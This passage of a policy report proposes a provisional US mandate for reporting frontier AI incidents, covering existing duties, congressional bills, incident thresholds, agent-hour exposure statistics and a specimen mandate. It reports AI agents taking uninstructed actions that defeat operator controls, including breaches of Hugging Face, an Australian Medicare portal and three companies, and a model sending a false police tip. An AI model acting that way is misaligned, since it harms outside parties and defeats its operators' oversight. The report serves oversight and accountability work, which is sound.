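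The memorandum seems to refer to the Accord signed ten days earlier and, if so, does not fill the gap. Companies joined the Accord voluntarily, and its published commitments cover controls and audits, not notice to the government. Its six signatories also cannot bind the rest of the industry. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, so a false claim about audits might have consequences. Failure to disclose an incident would be harder to punish on that ground unless the company had promised to disclose it.

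The Paperwork Reduction Act is another obstacle. The published demand has no OMB control number, so if the Act applies, a company could use the omission as a defence against any penalty. The Force might reply that it asked for notice in general terms and did not set identical questions. That argument could exempt the demand from the Act, but it would make it harder to prove that a company had failed to report something specific.

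The charter of the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force proposed examining whether AI laboratories "should be legally required" to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This suggests that the companies did not already have such a duty. The Force may recommend one in its report, which is due in the first half of February 2027 whether the deadline is counted from the Force's announcement or its charter.

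A demand that is not legally binding can still change what companies do. Developers want government contracts and good relations with officials who can investigate them, and a company that hid a serious incident after October could not easily claim that it did not know what the government expected. But Anthropic made its disclosure before the Force issued the statement, so that disclosure is not evidence that the demand works. Without a count of the incidents that companies found but did not disclose, later disclosures will not show whether it works either.

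### The duties compared

The table includes the two federal efforts that ended or never began, for comparison with the current duties. It omits Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, because its reporting deadline, start date and review terms are unconfirmed.

| Duty | Deadline for reports | Is it provisional? | When does it end? | Does it lead to a later standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
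| Executive Order 14110 | Ongoing, from January 2024 | Only its technical thresholds | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Commerce was to set new thresholds, not a safety standard |
| BIS proposed rule of 2024 | Quarterly, with answers in 30 days | No | Never took effect | No commitment |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No | No end date | No; the state reviews annually who is covered |
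| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No | No end date | No commitment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Only the code | No end date for the duty | A harmonised standard may succeed the code, but need not use the reports |
| October 2026 statement | Immediately | Unclear | None stated | Officials are designing a reporting process; no safety standard promised |

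The state and European reporting duties can supply data for a future standard even though they are not provisional. They are less useful for that purpose because they cover almost only serious harm, and because the incident reports do not have to include exposure figures, such as how many hours a company's agents ran.

### Bills before Congress

The bill that comes closest to a provisional mandate is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It starts with testing rather than incident reports. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and supply information on request, which could include the model's code and weights. They could not deploy a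 model without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The programme would test models for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons, and collect data on how likely these are. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the programme's findings. The plan could recommend standards, certification or licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

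This design has an interim duty, compulsory data, an end date and a stated use for the results. It would avoid the main problem with counting incidents, because testers can look for a dangerous ability before it causes harm. But if the department took all 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only about nine months of results for the first plan. Tests in that time might cover one or two generations of a company's models, and Congress would have to decide how far the findings apply to the next generation.

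Under the bill, the secretary would recommend a permanent framework, but only Congress could adopt it. If Congress neither acted on the plan nor renewed the programme, the tests and the duty to take part in them would end in the seventh year. Congress would then have to renew the programme or have no federal rule, and would face the same temptation to extend an interim measure that kept TSA's pipeline directives in place.

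The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, deals more directly with conduct. According to CFO Dive, the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict the development or use of an advanced model after a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The department would have to learn of the danger in time to use this power. Incident reports would help, but the most useful evidence might come from a company's internal tests, before anything goes wrong.

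Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Under the new version, states could keep experimenting with stricter rules, but developers might have to file different reports about the same event.

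Two other proposals address reporting: the AI Incident Reporting Act from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and draft legislation from Anthropic. Neither is known to contain an end date or a commitment to turn reports into a safety standard, the features that distinguish the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A bill limited to incident reporting might still pass more easily than one that lets the government block a model, and Congress could later add a process for setting a standard.

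### What the November election changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report that they took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few undecided, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees that decide which bills get a hearing, and several have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

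The current bills will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI, so he might veto a strict bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

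This gives Republican sponsors more influence than the size of the majority suggests. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. It already has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and investigate the causes of AI malfunctions. Hawley's support could similarly help the evaluation bill in the Senate. A FRONTIER Act without Obernolte might pass the House on Democratic votes alone and then stall.

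Democrats may also slow each other down. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Even without agreement on a bill, Congress can hold hearings on the disclosures and subpoena records from individual companies. Those hearings and subpoenas would produce detailed accounts of a few incidents, probably the most notorious ones, but not uniform reports from the whole industry.

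The states may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Many of the winning candidates campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so they may not impose new duties on frontier developers. If more states adopt such duties, using the same definition of an incident would make the data far more useful than adding another set of deadlines would. California's yearly review would also be more useful if the legislature extended it to that definition.

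## Designing a provisional reporting mandate for frontier AI

No existing duty to report frontier AI incidents requires a regulator to use the reports to write a safety standard. Researchers have proposed different improvements to these duties, partly because they want the reports for different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. Some systems were meant to help an industry learn from its failures, and others to hold companies responsible. Few did both, because companies tend to tell more to a body that cannot punish them, but a regulator must know who did what to punish anyone.

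The main purpose of a provisional mandate is to gather evidence for a permanent standard. But in the industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory reports usually go to a regulator. The mandate must therefore be designed so that companies report candidly even though they know the recipient may later regulate them.

### Who reports

Current laws mostly identify frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models. Ansari (2026) objected in *Beyond Training* that these thresholds don't account for what happens after training, when a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, trying many answers or using software tools. In his illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work per question. The second model's developer would then fall below both the American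 and the European thresholds. Ansari still considered training compute useful for a first screening. An agency could use it to draw up an initial list of companies, like NHTSA's list for crash reports, and add others whose models show dangerous abilities in tests.

The developer is not always the first to see an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party. Those parties' own logs are valuable evidence because the agent usually cannot alter them.

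Extra sources can make incident data more complete, as they have in aviation. Wei and Heim cited a study estimating that the FAA learned of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the total and added details to another 7 per cent. For AI, the duty to report could cover developers and the companies they hire to test models, with a voluntary channel for everyone else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs "citizen reporting" and found only two organisations actively collecting them for AI.

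A voluntary channel will miss many events. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 per cent told a government agency. Companies that build services on a frontier model should therefore have to pass serious complaints on to its developer.

### Which events and measurements

An early proposal asked for almost everything a government might want to know. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, divided the information into three categories:

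- development and deployment, including current and planned training runs;
- risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses;
- mitigations, including technical safeguards and the company's own risk management.

Earlier writers wanted governments to anticipate risks, but they wrote before the breakouts of 2026, when officials knew little about the technology. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, focuses on learning from past failures. It recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A law that covers only products on sale would miss many of the events that prompted the brief.

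A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. These disclosures would describe a process, so companies could make them before any accident happened. Officials could use them to detect that development is speeding up or that people are checking less of the work. But the disclosures would provide little information about how often agents exceed their instructions, so they belong in a mandate only if the planned standard would cover AI research itself.

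The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, separates information sharing from incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for channels that reinforce one another. NIST workshop slides with the same title (2026) define information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. The distinction is useful because a single form for both will either be too long to file quickly or leave out what researchers need.

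A provisional mandate should collect only the data the agency needs to answer its question. If the agency wants to know which safeguards keep agents within their tasks, it needs data on incidents, near misses, hours of operation and the safeguards in use, but not the details of a model's architecture.

### Where to set the threshold

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". According to the National Law Review, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures used to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of becoming one.

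These definitions depend on whether the operator lost control, regardless of harm. If an agent breaks into another company's computers but damages nothing, it has caused a control incident, while a safety engineer who defines incidents by harm would call it a near miss. A reporting form must state which definition applies so that developers classify the same event the same way.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the European Union, though Fischer and Presta wrote that the EU's binding definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover the breach, because it caused none of the serious harms it lists. The European Commission's non-binding guidance does include cybersecurity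 breaches. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

| Threshold | What makes an event reportable | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic risk | Not reportable, according to officials |
| EU AI Act | Death or other serious harm | Disputed |
| NIST's control incident (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed action that defeats the operator's controls | Appears to qualify |
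| GovAI's proposal | Also near misses, and events in training, evaluation and internal use | Would qualify |

New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition as California, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met it. A mandate that uses this definition as its reporting threshold therefore cannot supply the data for a standard on breakouts.

NIST's definition also has a gap. It treats an action as instructed if an adversary directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. This suits research into why agents misbehave unprompted, but it could create a loophole in a compulsory rule. Wei and Heim described American data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Some companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about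 breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A developer often will not know in the first few days whether an adversary was involved, so it should have to report the event anyway and state the cause later.

A low threshold can produce too many reports. One estimate cited by Wei and Heim put near misses in healthcare at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI were similar, 15 harmful events could come with 4,500 near misses, and NIST's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" could include many more. The agency could ask for individual reports only on control incidents and collect near misses as monthly totals. It could also define near misses so that software can count them, for example as actions that would have been control incidents if an automatic check or a person had not stopped them.

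Companies will object to the burden, especially since 22 US federal agencies already have at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The agency can respond by accepting one short form for several duties. If ten developers each filed 40 incident reports a year, at 20 hours each, and 12 monthly returns, at 10 hours each, each developer would spend 920 hours a year. The total would be 9,200 hours, less than half of NHTSA's current estimate for crash reporting. These figures are invented, and a serious investigation would require far more work, but they suggest that the paperwork alone is manageable for companies of this size.

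### The deadline

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The Mitiga executive put the time from breach to notification at 84 days. If both figures are right, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach, and a 72-hour reporting deadline starting at discovery would have cut the total only to about 57 days. Anthropic likewise took 72 days to detect the false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police.

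The mandate should therefore require developers to search their agents' logs for incidents. If they had to do this every 30 days, and the searches worked, most incidents would reach the agency within about five weeks. The time limit for reporting should start when anyone at the company has credible evidence of an incident, including a message from a victim, so that a slow internal review does not postpone the deadline.

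Wei and Heim suggested reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Phased reporting would also reduce the pressure to guess at a cause within three days.

### The exposure figure

Exposure matters as much for agents as for cars. It can be measured in agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, so 1,000 copies working for two hours make 2,000 agent-hours. Suppose that in one quarter Developer A reports 12 control incidents in 2 million agent-hours, and Developer B reports 3 in 200,000. A has four times as many incidents, but its rate is 6 per million agent-hours, while B's is 15.

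B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, but its rate is based on only three incidents. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A's 12 incidents are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a long-run average between 6.2 and 21.0. Dividing by A's 2 million hours gives a range of about 3 to 10 incidents per million hours. B's three incidents are compatible with an average between 0.6 and 8.8, which gives a range of about 3 to 44 per million hours.

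The data do not show which developer has the higher true incident rate. B ran one-eleventh of the total hours, and if both developers had the same true rate, B would still have three or more of the 15 incidents about 15 per cent of the time.

| Data | Developer A, per million agent-hours | Developer B, per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents this quarter | 6 (range 3 to 10) | 15 (range 3 to 44) |
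| Incidents once B has run 1 million hours at the same rate | 6 (range 3 to 10) | 15 (range 8 to 25) |
| Near misses this quarter: 240 for A, 60 for B | 120 (range 105 to 136) | 300 (range 229 to 386) |

More exposure would help. If B's incident rate held until it reached 1 million hours, it would have 15 incidents. The two ranges would still overlap slightly, but if the true rates were equal, the chance of B having so many of the incidents would be only 1.4 per cent. But at its present pace, B needs another year to reach 1 million hours and will probably have replaced the model by then.

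The agency can use near misses to tell the developers apart within the quarter because they are 20 times as common as incidents. But a developer with more near misses does not necessarily have more incidents. The comparison also assumes that both developers notice the same share of their near misses. If A's monitors caught only half and B's caught them all, the true rates would be 240 and 300, and the ranking would again be in doubt. The agency could test detection by planting harmless simulated violations and counting how many each developer found.

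Incidents may also share a cause. Anthropic attributed its breaches mainly to operational failures, and a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left test machines connected to the internet. If one such mistake caused eight of A's 12 incidents, A would have five separate causes to study instead of 12. Reports should link incidents that share a cause.

Exposure also has to be split by setting, as published figures show. Lebanon 24, a news site relaying a sponsored article on BleepingComputer, reported that one developer had disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 43 per million. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 test runs, a rate about 1,900 times higher. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explained, the British testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so their result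 is not a failure rate for products on sale. They also counted 19 actions in those 10 runs, so counting actions instead of runs nearly doubles the rate.

Hours are also an imperfect measure because a faster agent can do more in each one, so developers could report the number of actions as well. If a new model takes twice as many actions per hour and has twice as many incidents per hour, its incident rate per action has not changed, but the people supervising it have less time to respond to each incident.

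### Protection for those who report

Fear of lawsuits can affect what developers write in their reports and may also lead them to keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cited a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbours, which protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting system. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. A pilot suits a provisional mandate because nobody knows how much protection developers need. The agency could compare how promptly and fully developers report before and after the pilot begins.

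A safe harbour can be narrow enough to meet its opponents' fair objection that immunity would let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report. It would keep a timely and complete report out of lawsuits and penalty proceedings but leave the underlying logs available to courts, so an injured person could still sue. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose this protection.

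The agency should offer employees a confidential channel, because fear of being identified is a main reason that individuals do not report. Anonymity works less well for companies. Kolt and colleagues suggested removing developers' names from reports shared with competitors, but acknowledged that readers might work out the source from the tests described. Readers often would, because there are only a handful of developers. The agency also needs the names to calculate rates and ask follow-up questions.

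Reporting duties can also discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues warned that some developers might test less rigorously if they had to disclose the results. Exposure figures are a partial check on this. If a developer's incidents fall by half because it ran half as many tests, its monthly return will show the drop in testing.

### Who investigates, and from what records

After the incidents of 2026, companies decided for themselves how much outside scrutiny to accept. OpenAI allowed a third party to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI considered the voluntary investigations too limited to answer some important questions. GovAI wants independent investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, with follow-up to confirm that developers have fixed what failed. The European rules do not require an outside investigation.

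The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model for investigating incidents. Wei and Heim credited its lack of regulatory power, among other factors, with making companies more willing to cooperate. With a separate investigator, a regulator also wouldn't have to judge whether its own rules had contributed to an incident. Whoever investigates needs to meet the criteria that Kolt and colleagues set for government recipients, which include technical competence, independence and the ability to keep sensitive information secure.

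According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may behave differently under similar conditions. Crash investigators seldom face this problem. For an AI incident, the original records may be the only evidence. GovAI recommends specifying what developers must preserve and making it easier to establish which agent took an action. The records should include actions that a safeguard blocked, because those are near misses.

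### What the agency publishes

Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments see details of how developers build and train models. Information on harms and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to developers that submit reports of their own. That access gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but the incentive matters less under a mandate, which requires every covered developer to report.

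Developers already share some information privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found the details of its use unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the arrangement works well, and regulators cannot base a public standard on information they have not seen.

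Some secrecy is justified because an exact account of how an agent got past a defence could help an attacker repeat it. But the agency can publish each developer's incident and exposure figures without those details, and add the general cause once the developer has fixed the weakness. It should decide in advance which items are confidential, as NHTSA did, to avoid arguing over every report. GovAI also wants the lessons shared with other developers, who may have made the same mistake.

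### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Supporters of AI incident reporting often cite the FAA's voluntary programmes, especially the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, removes names from the reports and has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim doubted that AI developers would support a similar scheme as readily as airlines did. When American railways copied the aviation system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. A mandate would require companies to take part, so the FAA's compulsory inspections of Boeing 737s are a closer precedent, though that comparison also has limits.

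Because there are so few developers, an agency can name them all, meet their engineers and notice quickly when one stops reporting. But it also has far fewer independent comparisons to learn from. The 737 inspections covered 1,911 aircraft on the US register, each a separate check on the same part, while ten developers would have ten different sets of safeguards, even if their agents run for millions of hours. Regular private meetings with so few companies also increase the risk that the regulator will come to share their point of view.

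Models change much faster than aircraft. The FAA spent more than five years refining its inspections of one part, and its early reports were still relevant at the end. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period. The comparison with aircraft holds better for safeguards that stay in use from one model to the next, such as a human check before an agent makes a payment. The agency still has to keep testing whether new models can bypass them.

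Developers often see events that nobody else can, just as cracks inside a 737 were invisible to the public until airlines looked for them. The FAA ordered airlines to inspect for cracks and report the results even when they found none. An AI regulator could likewise order developers to search their agents' logs and report the results of every search. But a developer can delete a log or never create it, whereas a crack stays in the metal for the next inspector to find. Outsiders provide some check, since victims, independent researchers and government testers have all brought incidents to light.

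Secrecy is a greater obstacle in AI than in aviation. Wei and Heim noted that developers have been reluctant to share technical details of their models, and competition gives them a reason not to. Aircraft manufacturers have trade secrets too, yet the FAA will not approve a design without seeing the relevant engineering data. That precedent suggests that overcoming secrecy depends more on legal authority than on technology. But the details of an AI vulnerability may be more useful to an attacker than the location of a crack in an aircraft, so the agency would need better security than the FAA needs for inspection reports.

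The comparison with aviation is weakest on how to measure safety. The FAA already knew how strong a damaged aircraft had to be, so it could turn data on cracks into an inspection schedule. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a regulator could count control incidents accurately for three years and still not know what rate is acceptable. NIST (2026) catalogued gaps and open questions in monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review.

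EPA required water systems to treat drinking water for *Cryptosporidium* instead of setting a limit on it. An AI regulator could similarly require a safeguard that the data show to be effective, without setting a maximum incident rate. It would have to find such a safeguard first, so the mandate should collect data on which safeguards each group of agents used.

### What ends the mandate

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued that incident reports can give governments feedback for correcting how they regulate AI. This works only if someone is required to act on the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of how to implement California's law, starts from the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. It presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies, including federal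 ones, and says the law should not be the final word.

The study's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and governments verify the results, comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Loring's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the California report also recommended thresholds that adapt over time. In the study's view, how officials sort incoming incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

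Lock-in is thus a reasonable objection even to a reporting duty. Companies will build software around the first definition of an incident, and officials will want to keep their data comparable. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) partly answered this objection in *From Principles to Rules* by recommending that regulators start with broad principles under close supervision and move towards specific rules as they learn. This approach depends on assumptions that may not hold everywhere, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and can cope with uncertain rules. Where those assumptions fail, Schuett and colleagues thought more specific rules might be better from the start.

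The same reasoning suggests that a provisional mandate should define reports precisely, because they have to be comparable, but allow flexibility in safeguards, because they are still developing. If a definition changes, developers can report under both versions for a few months so that analysts can link the two series. Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, similarly argued that Australia should first test a common template on government agencies and high-impact systems, then widen the register as regulators learn.

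The mandate should set a date by which the agency must decide, but the amount of data should influence when it can. Suppose agents have 6 incidents per million hours under one safeguard and 3 under another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the agency would need about 8 million agent-hours under each. Four developers that each log as many agent-hours as Developer A would reach the required 16 million in two quarters if they split their hours evenly between the safeguards. If the second safeguard reduced the rate only from 6 to 5, the agency would need about 86 million hours under each, and the models might change too much in the meantime for the comparison to be meaningful.

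Even a clear difference between companies could mislead if the more careful ones also chose the better safeguard. The agency would learn more if developers introduced a new safeguard for some of their agents before others, because the agency could then compare agents within the same company.

NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance and examine what reports about AI should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance is voluntary, but a regulator could adopt its definitions in a permanent, binding rule once developers had tried them.

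### A specimen mandate

The following text and its numbers are illustrative, and no legislature or agency has proposed it. It assumes that Congress has imposed the reporting duty directly by statute, so that a lapse in paperwork approval would not excuse a company from reporting. The timetable allows for the 17 months the FAA took to turn its powered-lift proposal into a published rule.

1. **Question.** The agency will use the reports to find out how often AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that defeat their operators' controls, and which safeguards reduce the rate.
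2. **Who reports.** The duty covers developers that the agency names because of their training compute or their models' test results, and companies that test models for them. Anyone else may report voluntarily.
3. **Events.** Companies must report every control incident, as NIST defines it, in training, evaluation, internal use or customer use. They must also report an event that would qualify except that an adversary may have directed it. A near miss is an action that would have been reportable if a safeguard or a person had not stopped it.
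4. **Deadlines.** A company must send a short notice within 72 hours of having credible evidence of an incident, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. A fuller report is due within 30 days. Developers must search their agents' logs at least every 30 days.
5. **Monthly figures.** Each developer must report agent-hours, agent actions and near misses, divided by setting, model version and main safeguards. It must file even if it has had no incidents.
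6. **Records and investigation.** Companies must keep logs, including blocked actions, for three years. An independent body will investigate any incident in which an agent enters an outside party's systems without permission, and may investigate others.
7. **Protection.** Nobody may use a timely, complete and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. This does not protect the underlying records or conduct. Employees may report confidentially.
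8. **Publication.** Every quarter, the agency will publish incidents, near misses and exposure for each developer, with ranges of uncertainty. It may withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack until the developer has fixed the weakness.
9. **Review and trigger.** After 12 months, the agency will publish a review of whether the data can answer the question in clause 1. It must propose a permanent rule within 60 days if the data show, at the 95 per cent level, that one safeguard produces a lower incident rate than another in comparable use. By the end of month 18, it must in any case either propose a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. If an incident causes a death or disrupts critical infrastructure, it must decide within 60 days whether to impose interim limits.
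10. **End.** The mandate ends when a permanent rule takes effect, or after 36 months if that comes first. The agency may extend it once, for up to 12 months, and only if it has already proposed a permanent rule.
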